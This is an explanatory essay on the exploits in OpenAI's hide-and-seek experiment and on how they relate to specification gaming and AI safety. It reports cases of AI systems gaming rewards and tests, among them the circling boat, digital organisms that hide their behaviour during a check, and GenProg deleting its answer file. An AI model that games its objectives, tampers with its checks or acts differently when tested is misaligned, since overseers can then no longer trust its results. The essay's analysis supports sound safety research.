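Box surfing is creative by Lehman and colleagues' definition because it was new to the people who built the game and it got seekers into forts. The definition doesn't require the surfer to have had an idea, and no evidence suggests that it had one. Seekers came across the trick by accident during training, which then reinforced it. A trained seeker that surfs is repeating behavior that this process produced. If anything here deserves to be called creative, it is the whole process of training and competition rather than any single agent.

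In everyday speech, calling someone creative also implies that they could solve a different problem. A person who had worked out how to build a fort, for example, would know how to build a shelter around a cylinder with boxes. Baker's hope about unsolved problems depends on this ability, but the transfer tests offer little evidence of it.

The definition also covers behaviour that admirers of the agents might not want to call creative. Pushing a ramp through a wall was as original as box surfing and at least as effective. "Effective" here means only that the behaviour earned reward, whether through a bug or a good idea.

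## The case for entertaining glitches

A ramp sliding out through a solid wall is also funny, and many people who covered the experiment treated it that way. They saw the exploits as bugs in a toy world, enjoyable to watch but not very important. Some also called the behaviour cheating, which is probably a stronger claim than they intended.

### Bots that cheat and bots that surf

Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* mentions cheating only in its headline. The article describes bots that "exploit glitches", gives the example of ramps shoved through walls, and ends with Baker's hope that AI might solve problems people can't. Engadget left out box surfing, while TechCrunch and Quanta Magazine made the opposite choice. Engadget's choice suits its headline, because a vanishing ramp looks much more like cheating than a seeker riding a box does.

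Journalists were already using the word "cheating" for game-playing AI. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) covered a program that learned eight Atari games through a kind of digital evolution. In the arcade game Q*bert, the program found a software bug that gave it points and learned to get further by killing its own character at the right moment. The word "cheating" in the headline covers both tricks, although deliberately losing a life doesn't break the rules of Q*bert.

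Other writers treated the glitches as comedy, without accusing anybody. Benson thought they were possibly the most entertaining part of the experiment. Doyle's *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* (2019) opens by saying that doing anything 380 million times would probably drive a person mad, then uses the AI's achievement, "It learned to surf," as the punchline.

Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, wrote in 2021 that the hiders learned to "bend the game's physics" and throw the ramps off the field, after which the seekers started skating around on blocks. That order can't be quite right, because a seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box. Hackaday's version is a better story, but it makes throwing the ramps away look like one of the six stages.

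### How Two Minute Papers tells it

The fullest comic telling is *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!*, a video hosted by Károly Zsolnai-Fehér on Two Minute Papers, a YouTube channel about new research. It presents the story as a series of increasingly strange surprises, with chapter headings such as "Start - Pandemonium!", "They learned what?!" and "It gets even weirder".

ChatTube's *OpenAI's Innovative Experiment in Hide and Seek*, an automatic summary of the video, outlines the narration. It introduces the ramp as an object shaped like a doorstop, which the hiders later learn to steal. A little over two minutes into the video, a seeker uses a ramp to get on top of a box, which the summary describes as the moment the AI breaks the game. It attributes this to a missing check for whether an agent is on the floor, which places the fault in the software.

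The comedy also gives the agents personalities. At one point the hiders build their shelter right next to the seekers, which ChatTube presents as a show of dominance. The reward did not depend on the shelter's distance from the seekers, so if the hiders built close to them, it was because the spot worked.

Players usually say that a trick breaks a game when it is so strong that nothing else is worth trying. Box surfing was never that strong, since the hiders could lock the boxes and often did, but endless running was, at least for a while. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, that early builds of the arena had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall (probably one of the long boxes), then held it in front of them and backed away from the seekers forever, and they always won. OpenAI's caption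 describes endless running as rare, so the two accounts may refer to different builds. The designers then added outer walls and a penalty, the latter presumably as a backup. If they had left the arena open, the hiders would have had little reason to build a fort, and there might have been no video.

### Why the tricks can look harmless

There is a serious argument behind the jokes, and it concerns what the agents could know. In training, dragging a ramp to the edge of the arena and locking it is a series of actions followed by more reward, and so is pushing the ramp through the wall. Nothing marks the second as a bug. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew how solid walls behave, but the agents had never been in a world where walls worked properly.

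The people who built the game were also responsible for its flaws, and they discussed them the way programmers talk about debugging. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues attributed the exploits to "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". OpenAI introduced the clips as lessons from building environments, which it said was not easy.

The tricks also did almost no harm. One simulated team lost some reward, and the designers spent some time on fixes. The software generated a new arena for every game, so a ramp that the hiders had pushed out was back in the next one.

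People who play video games have enjoyed tricks like these for decades. *Super Mario 64*, released in 1996, has an endless staircase that blocks players with fewer than 70 stars. Players found that Mario keeps gaining speed if he jumps backwards up the stairs, until he moves so far between two checks of his position that he gets past the trap. This glitch is closely related to the agents' exploit with the ramp and the wall. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have planned whole routes around the backwards jump, and they agree on which glitches each category of run allows.

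A speedrunner knows what the staircase is for and enjoys beating it. But there is no sign that the agents understood what they were exploiting or enjoyed it, so the humor comes from the viewers.

### What "cheating" claims

Cheating means deliberately breaking a rule you know about to get ahead. A child who sets off before the count is over cheats at hide-and-seek, because the children agreed that the seeker would wait. OpenAI's seekers made no such agreement, and they could not have set off early because the software held them still for the first 96 steps. Dharna and colleagues make the general point that human players bring common sense to a game and respect unwritten limits, while an AI agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented".

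The closest thing to a rule that the agents could break was the penalty for leaving the play area. Even that did not forbid leaving, since a hider that ran off lost points and the game continued. Baker and colleagues report no penalty for surfing on a box or launching from a ramp. The charge of cheating therefore fails whether or not such an agent can know or intend anything. It would be fairer to accuse a system of cheating if it had been given the rules in words, understood them and acted against them anyway.

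The word still partly fits, because the agents did gain advantages that the designers would not have allowed if they had foreseen them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted creative strategies that a person might try and that didn't exploit flaws in the physics engine. Endless running and pushing ramps out through the walls don't meet that standard. Box surfing is harder to classify, because Baker and colleagues call it unwanted but kept the rule that allowed it.

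Athletes have also exploited gaps in the rules. In the early 1940s, a few very tall players in American college basketball stood near the hoop and swatted shots away just before they dropped in. Rule-makers banned this in 1944, but the earlier blocks were not cheating, because no rule had prohibited them.

### Whether the laughter hides something

The main objection is that people who laugh at a glitch may stop asking why it happened. Dharna and colleagues complain that stories like these mostly circulate informally, as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. They argue that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI and matters for safety. Two of their other stories seriously challenge the view that such behaviour is a glitch.

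Researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The reward kept going up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which they had control. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought for them. This is as funny as anything in hide-and-seek, but nothing in the score had indicated it. Box surfing also left only a slight trace in OpenAI's statistics, and a researcher who looked only at those might well have missed it.

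The other story involves physical hardware, so flaws in a simulator's physics can't explain it. In work published in 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell let an evolutionary algorithm wire up real transistors and scored the circuits on how steadily they produced a signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They had left out capacitors, which normally control the timing in such a circuit. One circuit still earned a nearly perfect score. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

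So the objection is right that a search for high scores turns up unintended solutions in very different settings. It's less clear how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising. Someone who finds the exploits funny can accept the general point and need only claim that such tricks are easy to spot and fix. That was roughly true of hide-and-seek, where people watched the games and nothing outside them was at stake. The StarCraft researchers found that such tricks can easily be missed.

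### Agents as game testers

One can also reply that finding bugs is a useful skill. Game companies pay people to play unfinished games for hours looking for bugs. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt at the video game company Electronic Arts to give some of that work to learning agents, and they cite the hide-and-seek paper as evidence that such agents can find exploits.

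Researchers tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. An agent played a lone forward and earned reward for scoring, plus some extra for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking promising shots. It had the same controls as a human player, and they limited how quickly it could act, so that a person could repeat whatever it found.

Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two weaknesses. In 20 separate runs, the agents settled on a snapshot from the left 9 times and a backhand from the right 11 times. A tester would have had to fix both before seeing a third. Fuchs and colleagues avoided this by training agents one after another and withholding the reward for any goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's, from within 2 metres of the same place. The hiders' ramp defence had a similar effect in hide-and-seek,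 because it stopped the seekers' old method from working.

Ten rounds of this took 14 hours on a single computer. When the researchers showed the results of their first trial to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The trial used an outdated version of the game that still had those flaws, so it showed that the agents could match human testers but not that they could find new exploits. An exploit that is harmless in a research arena can spoil a game that people have paid for, and Fuchs and colleagues don't reveal which six the agents found, to avoid helping players use them.

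*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) presents TITAN, a testing system built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Unlike the hockey agents, TITAN needs no training on the game first. In two commercial online role-playing games, it found four bugs that earlier methods had missed. It also did better than human testers at completing tasks and detecting bugs.

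Testing of this kind still depends on people. The hockey system produces a list of ways to score, and someone who knows the game has to decide which are exploits and which are just good hockey. The agents also surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot, which the software missed because it recorded a strategy only when a shot took place. The agents cannot confirm that a repair has worked, because each run explores differently and an exploit may fail to reappear by chance. A human tester has to try the old trick again by hand.

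## The case for misalignment

An agent that finds bugs is useful to a game company because someone reviews its exploits and fixes the game. AI safety researchers worry about the same ability in systems that nobody checks so closely. They see the hide-and-seek exploits as small examples of a general failure in which training produces whatever behaviour the objective and the environment allow, whether or not the designers intended it. They think it matters how the agents came to push a ramp out through a wall, even though doing so caused no harm.

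### What counts as specification gaming

Researchers usually call this failure specification gaming. In the 2020 DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets good marks for homework by copying someone else's answers. In one technical example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down.

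Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover both the reward and the designers' choice of training environment. This matters for hide-and-seek because the reward rule was not at fault in most of the exploits. Hiders that pushed the ramps out of the arena did stay hidden, and seekers that surfed into a fort did find someone. If "specification" meant only the reward, endless running would be the one clear case of a faulty specification, because the reward rule left out where a hider should be. In the broad sense, the specification also includes the movement rules and MuJoCo's errors, although nobody chose the errors.

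The intended outcome is harder to define. The designers wanted the hiders to hide, which they did, but also wanted tactics that would make sense in a physical world. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a scale from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, and admit that they have no objective way to divide that scale.

Many people call specification gaming "reward hacking", but they now use that term for several things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, separates what happens in training from "task gaming", in which a finished system does what a request literally says but not what it was meant to achieve, whatever the cause. In one example, a chatbot finds out that its haiku will be scored partly on the number of nature words, and writes "tree" five times in the first line. The hide-and-seek exploits fall into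 the training category, because reward reinforced each of them during training.

### The boat race

OpenAI had published an exploit before and presented it very differently. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for getting around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the race.

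Points for targets are an example of reward shaping, which gives small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In such a scheme, every situation s has a fixed value Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), leaving aside any discount for later rewards. A boat that returns to exactly the same situation earns nothing overall for the lap, because its gains and losses cancel. In CoastRunners, the boat could score from the same targets again whenever they reappeared, so every lap of the lagoon added points.

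Clark and Amodei called this harmless and amusing in a video game, but they treated it as a warning. Designers often cannot express exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. This usually works, but it sometimes leads to dangerous actions. OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from recordings of human players, having people give feedback during training, or training agents on many games so they could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei cautioned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might also infer that leaving it is unimportant where the stakes are higher.

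The hide-and-seek post contains no such warning and treats the exploits as a practical lesson about building environments. OpenAI thanks Clark for feedback on the post, so at least one person who commented on it knew the earlier example well. The reason for the difference may be that the boat was supposed to race and didn't, whereas the hide-and-seek team wanted to see what tactics would emerge and liked most of them.

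Hide-and-seek is in one respect more troubling than the boat race. The team gave no rewards for intermediate steps such as moving a box, and the +1 or −1 at each step measured hiding almost directly. The reward therefore lacked the fault that spoiled the boat race, yet the agents still found tactics that nobody wanted. Knowing what was wrong with the boat race's rewards would not have helped a designer foresee box surfing. Using recordings of human players would probably have prevented it, since people don't steer boxes while standing on them, but would also have defeated the purpose of the experiment.

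### How hide-and-seek became a safety example

The 2019 paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, connects the exploits to safety in one sentence near the end, where Baker and colleagues recommend research on generating environments without such unwanted behaviours. That sentence cites Lehman and colleagues' collection of stories about digital evolution and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in which Amodei and five co-authors described practical ways for AI systems to go wrong, including reward hacking. One of those co-authors, John Schulman, commented on the hide-and-seek manuscript. The recommendation is modest because it covers how to build better environments but not how to build agents that would not exploit a flawed one.

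Not all alignment researchers focused on the exploits. Rohin Shah summarised the work for an alignment newsletter in September 2019, and filed it under progress in reinforcement learning instead of technical alignment. The summary lists box surfing as one of six strategies, but Shah's comment is about training better agents. Each new tactic in hide-and-seek beat all the earlier ones, so an agent could forget its old skills without playing any worse. Shah suspected that this had made it harder for the agents to learn new tasks, and proposed games in which an agent must work out which strategy its opponent is using. The comment doesn't mention the exploits, which suggests that the misalignment reading wasn't obvious even to a specialist in alignment.

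People who collected such stories connected them to misalignment. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, had already gathered several, including a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, to encourage thought about how AI might misbehave. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and the first author of the 2020 post, combined the existing lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples and invited people to submit more. By April 2020 it had about 60. The spreadsheet also reached readers well outside AI safety. Kotaku, a video game news site, reported that it had drawn new attention after Jim Crawford, the developer of the puzzle series *Frog Fractions*, shared it on Twitter.

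Krakovna credits the hide-and-seek entry to the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes the paper's account of box surfing in a long list of rewards that went wrong. Krakovna's entry instead repeats OpenAI's captions for all four exploits, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that someone else posted online. The copy doesn't date the entry, but Krakovna must have added it after OpenAI published its results in September 2019 and before the copy was made. The copy includes an example from 2021, so it dates from that year or later. The entry introduces all four behaviours as ways to exploit the physics simulator, although box surfing and endless running don't need any error in the physics.

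The example reached policymakers in December 2021 through *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Rudner and Toner mention "surfing" on boxes alongside the boat race and a tic-tac-toe program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. They cite OpenAI's post for the surfing and refer readers to Krakovna's list for more examples. But they describe the surfers as simulated robots that exploited bugs to move in physically impossible ways. The movement is physically impossible, but it came from a rule OpenAI wrote, and the agents were plain spheres in the simulation.

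Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, which help to show where the gap was:

- The *ideal specification* is what the designers really want. In hide-and-seek, that was roughly a set of tactics that people would recognise and that would work with real objects.
- The *design specification* is what they actually build into the system, such as the reward for staying out of sight.
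- The *revealed specification* is what the system turns out to do, from building forts to pushing ramps through walls.

However, their briefing is mainly about objectives, and box surfing is an awkward example of a bad one. They advise policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour could result from pursuing it. Someone who asked this about hide-and-seek could have predicted from the reward rule alone that agents might run endlessly. Predicting box surfing would have required studying how the software moved the agents.

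### The argument in steps

The argument that these writers make, in different forms, goes roughly as follows:

1. Training finds behaviour that scores well under the reward and environment that the designers built, including behaviour they did not foresee.
2. In a complicated task, designers cannot foresee and rule out every high-scoring behaviour that they would not want.
3. Training on complicated tasks will therefore sometimes produce behaviour that scores well and that the designers do not want.
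4. As AI systems become more capable and take on more important work, such behaviour will become harder to prevent and more harmful.
5. Developers therefore need general methods against specification gaming, because fixing each exploit after it appears will not be enough.

Hide-and-seek strongly supports the claim that training finds unforeseen behaviour, because even the people who wrote the rules that allowed box surfing did not foresee it.

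Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight flaw, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to what the designer intended. Branwen similarly argues that most mistakes in a learning system make it slower or worse at its task, but that when the reward is wrong, a better algorithm becomes more useless or more dangerous. In hide-and-seek, the rule that made surfing possible was there from the first game, but the seekers needed about 380 million games to exploit it. With small batches, the agents didn't even reach ramp defence. Because the algorithm was the same throughout, the experiment is evidence about the amount of training rather than the quality of the algorithm, but improving either makes the search more thorough.

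The claim that designers cannot rule out every unwanted behaviour has weaker support. Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) argues for it using the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. An AI designing engine software might find the same trick, because it would not know the trick was off limits. Programmers who know the Volkswagen story can forbid that trick, but on this view there will always be others they haven't thought of.

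*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a similar case from digital evolution. A researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms copied themselves, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When he randomised the test's inputs to prevent this, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

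OpenAI's team had a milder version of this experience when it penalised hiders for standing near the walls and the hiders found a way to trap the seekers from a distance. Even so, hide-and-seek shows only that one capable team missed some loopholes. Programmers already knew that agents run out of arenas without walls, and a small change to the movement rule would have stopped the surfing. A more careful team might have caught both. But *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, another forum post, points out that better-protected training environments have not yet ended the problem for language models.

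Hide-and-seek provides no evidence for or against the claim about growing harm, because nothing outside the simulation was at stake. The agents also had no way to interfere with the reward itself, such as by editing the program that counted their points. Krakovna and colleagues call such interference reward tampering, and they point out that it becomes possible in the real world, where a reward function is stored on a computer that an agent might reach.

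GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by a kind of evolution, had more freedom to do this. Its score depended on how closely the repaired software's output matched a file of correct answers. *Specification Gaming Examples* records that it learned to delete the file and have the software output nothing.

The exploits also provide little evidence about a different kind of misalignment, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a failure that better specifications alone cannot prevent. (Rohin Shah, the first author, summarised hide-and-seek in 2019, and Krakovna is a co-author.) Suppose a hider has always found safety behind boxes. It might have learned to stay out of sight or to get behind a box. Both would earn the same reward in training, and the difference would show only in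 a new arena, perhaps one with transparent boxes. The exploits can't reveal such a difference, because they earned exactly the reward that the designers had set. They are evidence of a flawed specification, and they would look the same whatever goal, if any, the agents had learned.

### What a list of anecdotes can prove

A list of exploits shows that they can happen but not how often they do. Krakovna compiled the list partly because people who hear about a single exploit tend to reply that the designers should just close that loophole. That reply is less convincing after 50 examples, because each loophole looks obvious in hindsight but hardly anyone would have predicted all of them.

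Programs have also exploited flaws in physics simulators other than the one used for hide-and-seek. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists at least seven other cases. In one, a program searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place. In another, a program learning to land aircraft used forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, which gave it a perfect score.

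The list of sixty exploits doesn't show how common they are. People send in examples because they are surprising, and nobody sends in the training runs in which an agent did what its designers wanted. Sixty would be very few if researchers had reported every exploit from many thousands of experiments, but it would suggest a common problem if most researchers fix exploits without mentioning them.

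Stories also change as people repeat them. The legend in Branwen's title is about a neural network that seemed to spot tanks in photographs, until its makers found that it was only telling sunny days from cloudy ones. Branwen collected decades of versions that disagree about almost every detail, and concluded that the events probably never happened. The legend probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked after a talk in the 1960s. Branwen argues against retelling it even as a useful fiction, because listeners can't learn from it how common or serious the problem is.

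Accounts of real cases can also change in retelling. Armstrong and Krakovna both include a simulated bicycle from a 1998 experiment, which earned reward for getting closer to its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. In Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* it circles near its starting point, while in Krakovna's list it circles around the goal. Both versions illustrate the same lesson, but at least one is probably wrong. The hide-and-seek case is less prone to such errors because anyone can check a retelling against OpenAI's videos and paper.

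A few reliable examples are enough to support the claim that training will *sometimes* produce unwanted behaviour, and hide-and-seek is one. But the claim that fixing exploits one by one will not be enough depends on how often they occur and how many of them people catch, and OpenAI gave no rate. Its remark that agents exploit their environments "quite often" is a judgement from experience, and the only particular exploit whose frequency it described was endless running, which it said was rare.

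The ice hockey experiments at Electronic Arts come closer to measuring how often training produces unwanted behaviour, because the researchers repeated the same training many times. But they tested only one unfinished game and were looking for weaknesses in it. To get a fair estimate, researchers would have to choose a range of tasks before knowing how training would turn out, train agents on all of them, and count the unwanted behaviours by watching the agents as well as checking their scores.

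## Whether the exploits were failures or good play

A researcher counting unwanted behaviours first has to decide which ones were unwanted. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI classify box surfing in two ways. They present it as the fifth of six stages in the agents' progress, but in their closing discussion they list it among "unwanted behaviors", along with running away behind a box and exploiting errors in the physics.

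The two verdicts apply different standards. According to the paper's abstract, each stage put new pressure on the other team to adapt. Surfing did that, because hiders who had been safe after locking the ramps now had to lock the boxes too. The closing discussion is about building environments, so its standard is whether the arena worked as its designers intended. It didn't, because seekers could steer a box while standing on it, even if they were playing well.

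Whether the exploits were failures therefore depends on what the designers wanted, and they wanted several things. In the game, the hiders' goal is to hide and the seekers' goal is to find them. But Quanta Magazine reports that the programmers didn't care who won and wanted to see how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools. They also hoped for tactics that people would recognise and might want a robot to use. Surfing fit the aim of seeing what competition would produce, and Baker told the magazine that it was unexpected but "exciting". It was much less like the humanlike skills they hoped for, since no person could do it.

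### Testing an algorithm or getting a job done

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways of looking at an exploit. Developers of learning algorithms want to know how well an algorithm can achieve whatever objective they give it. They often test this on Atari games, and for these tests it doesn't matter whether the agent succeeds by skill or through a loophole. An exploit is even a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective. But someone who needs Lego blocks stacked has no use for an agent that earns its reward without stacking them. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this problem to how the task was specified, not to the algorithm.

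Lehman and colleagues describe a dispute between people who held these two views. William Punch was working with physicists to find new low-energy structures of carbon, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled out that case. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then found another structure that scored very well and broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

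An exploit can also ruin a test of an algorithm, so the algorithm developer's view is too generous in one respect. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on whether evolved neural networks could learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were safe to eat. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The software always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by eating every other item. Although these researchers were studying learning algorithms, they could not treat the exploit as a good sign, because they could no longer tell from a perfect score whether a network had learned anything. They fixed the problem by shuffling the order.

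An exploit is therefore good news for a tester who only wants to know how high an algorithm can push a score. If the score is meant to measure a skill, the exploit makes it a poor measure of that skill. Endless running would have done this in hide-and-seek, because if hiders could always win by running away, the researchers would have learned nothing about whether competition leads to tool use. Surfing did not cause this problem, since hiders and seekers had already been using boxes and ramps for hundreds of millions of games when it appeared.

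### The Lego block and Move 37

The flipped Lego block is at the undesirable end of the scale that Krakovna and colleagues use for unexpected solutions. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but a fuller description of stacking would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

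Move 37 is at the desirable end. The program AlphaGo played it in 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Like the flipped block, it was an unexpected way to reach the objective.

The examples along the scale differ in how correct the specification is. The rules of Go define winning completely, and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so a legal move that helped it win could not be a loophole, however strange it looked. The Lego reward described only part of what its designers wanted.

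This makes the scale hard to use as a test, because placing a behaviour on it requires knowing how well the specification matched the intention, and people usually disagree about that. This is presumably why Krakovna and colleagues found no objective way to divide the scale.

Some cases are easy to judge as failures because the behaviour is clearly not what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher named Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first measured the highest point reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Instead of jumping, creatures evolved a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high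 into the air and improved the best scores almost tenfold.

Lehman and colleagues compare such results to obeying the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit, and remark that people often call lawyers creative for finding loopholes. The designers' intent is harder to identify in hide-and-seek. If the goal is a stack of blocks, researchers can check whether the blocks are stacked, but a team that wants to see which tactics emerge has no target result to compare them with.

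### Five behaviours compared

Asking the same questions about ordinary ramp climbing and the four exploits shows where the difficulty lies.

| Behaviour | Did it earn reward as written? | Did it serve the aim of the game? | Did it serve the aim of the research? | Did the designers keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp climbing | Yes | Yes, seekers found hiders | Yes, it was tool use that people recognise | Yes |
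| Box surfing | Yes | Yes, seekers found hiders | Partly, it was a new tactic but physically impossible | Yes, they left the movement rule alone |
| Endless running | Yes, until the designers penalised it | Partly, hiders stayed hidden but left the arena | No, seekers had no answer to it | No, they added walls and a penalty |
| Ramp removal | Yes | Yes, hiders stayed hidden | No, it needed a physics error and took away the tools | Unclear, they reported a penalty only for a simpler version |
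| Ramp launching | Yes, if the seeker then saw a hider | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, it seems to have needed a physics error | Unclear, they reported no remedy |

All five behaviours could earn reward, and training reinforces whatever does, so reward can't separate good play from failure. The aim of the game does little more to separate them. A hider that has pushed both ramps out through the wall is very well hidden. Only endless running is doubtful, because a player who leaves the play area has arguably stopped playing.

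The exploits differ more clearly when judged by the aim of the research, which was for each tactic to provoke a counter-tactic. Climbing and surfing both did. Seekers had no counter to endless running in the early builds, and the hiders always won. Ramp removal would probably have ended the sequence of tactics too if the hiders had managed it in every game, since surfing depends on ramps. Launching left the hiders with a defence, but launching is unlikely to work with a real ramp and wall.

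OpenAI made a similar distinction in its own captions, which are reprinted in Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition*. It labeled both ramp tricks "ramp exploitation" but gave surfing and running plain descriptive names. Running is the exception, since the designers worked harder to stop it than to stop any of the others.

When designers remove a behaviour, that is fairly good evidence that they didn't want it. OpenAI says it penalised agents for going too far outside the play area to keep them in "a reasonable space", so it clearly didn't want them to run away endlessly. Keeping a behaviour is weaker evidence that designers wanted it. Surfing appeared only after about 380 million games, so a team that changed the movement rule then would have had to spend days retraining and would have lost its most surprising result.

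Designers with a product to sell have less reason to hesitate. In the 2005 video game *NERO*, players trained robots that evolved during play, and put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the game engine. The team fixed the bug because players couldn't use walls to teach robots that could walk over them.

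### When the hiders walled in the seekers

A behaviour can be unintended without exploiting an error. The clearest case is in the food-collecting variant, where the researchers had hoped the hiders would build a fort around the food. The hiders instead walled the motionless seekers into a corner.

Walling in the seeker with boxes before the search began fully served the aim of the game, since a trapped seeker earns no reward. It also served much of the aim of the research, because the hiders used objects as tools and prepared for a threat in advance. The tactic did not depend on impossible physics, and people could do the same with real furniture. Children would probably object, though, if the hiders trapped the seeker during the count.

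Like surfing, the trap came from a rule with a consequence that the designers had apparently not considered. They immobilised the seekers to give the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena, but the seekers could still be pushed. The trap is an exploit if every unforeseen consequence of a rule counts as one. It seems more acceptable than surfing mainly because it would work outside the simulation.

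### Creativity and control

The food game is a small example of a problem that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) consider basic to this kind of research in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. Clune and Lehman had also led the collection of digital-evolution stories. The three contrast directed search, in which designers specify the result they want and optimise for it, with open-ended search, in which designers set up conditions that might keep producing new things. They ask whether anyone can restrict an open-ended search enough to make its products safe without losing the inventiveness that made it worth running.

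One of their examples is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. Programs survived by copying themselves, and there was no score to maximise. According to Lehman and colleagues, some programs evolved to drop their own copying code and run a neighbour's instead, and others evolved to steal processor time from these parasites. This would be a serious fault in accounting software, but Ray had hoped for an interesting ecology, so for him it was a success. He had expected that getting one might take years, but it appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

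Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a search can depart from what its designers want. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures they build in. The *agent incentives* are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn. In a directed search, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective, while in an open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which pressures will lead to something good.

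Hide-and-seek is partly open-ended in this sense. OpenAI rewarded the agents for staying out of sight or for finding someone, but it had no use for skilled hiders as such. It hoped that competition over hiding would lead to tool use. The agents did learn to build forts and use ramps, but the same pressure also produced surfing and vanishing ramps. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such a designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives without deciding what anyone will make.

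Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that a gap between incentive and result can be good. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, yet people use birth control and spend their lives on art, justice or mathematics. Ecoffet and colleagues think that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what evolution selected for. If so, restricting agents to the explicit incentive might prevent the best outcomes as well as the worst.

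This is a serious argument for tolerating surprises, but it judges the result from the perspective of the creatures that evolved. Unlike evolution, OpenAI's designers had goals, and an agent that went beyond its incentives might do something valuable by its own standards but useless or harmful by theirs. The hide-and-seek exploits also aren't examples of going beyond an incentive, because the agents were collecting the reward they had been trained to collect.

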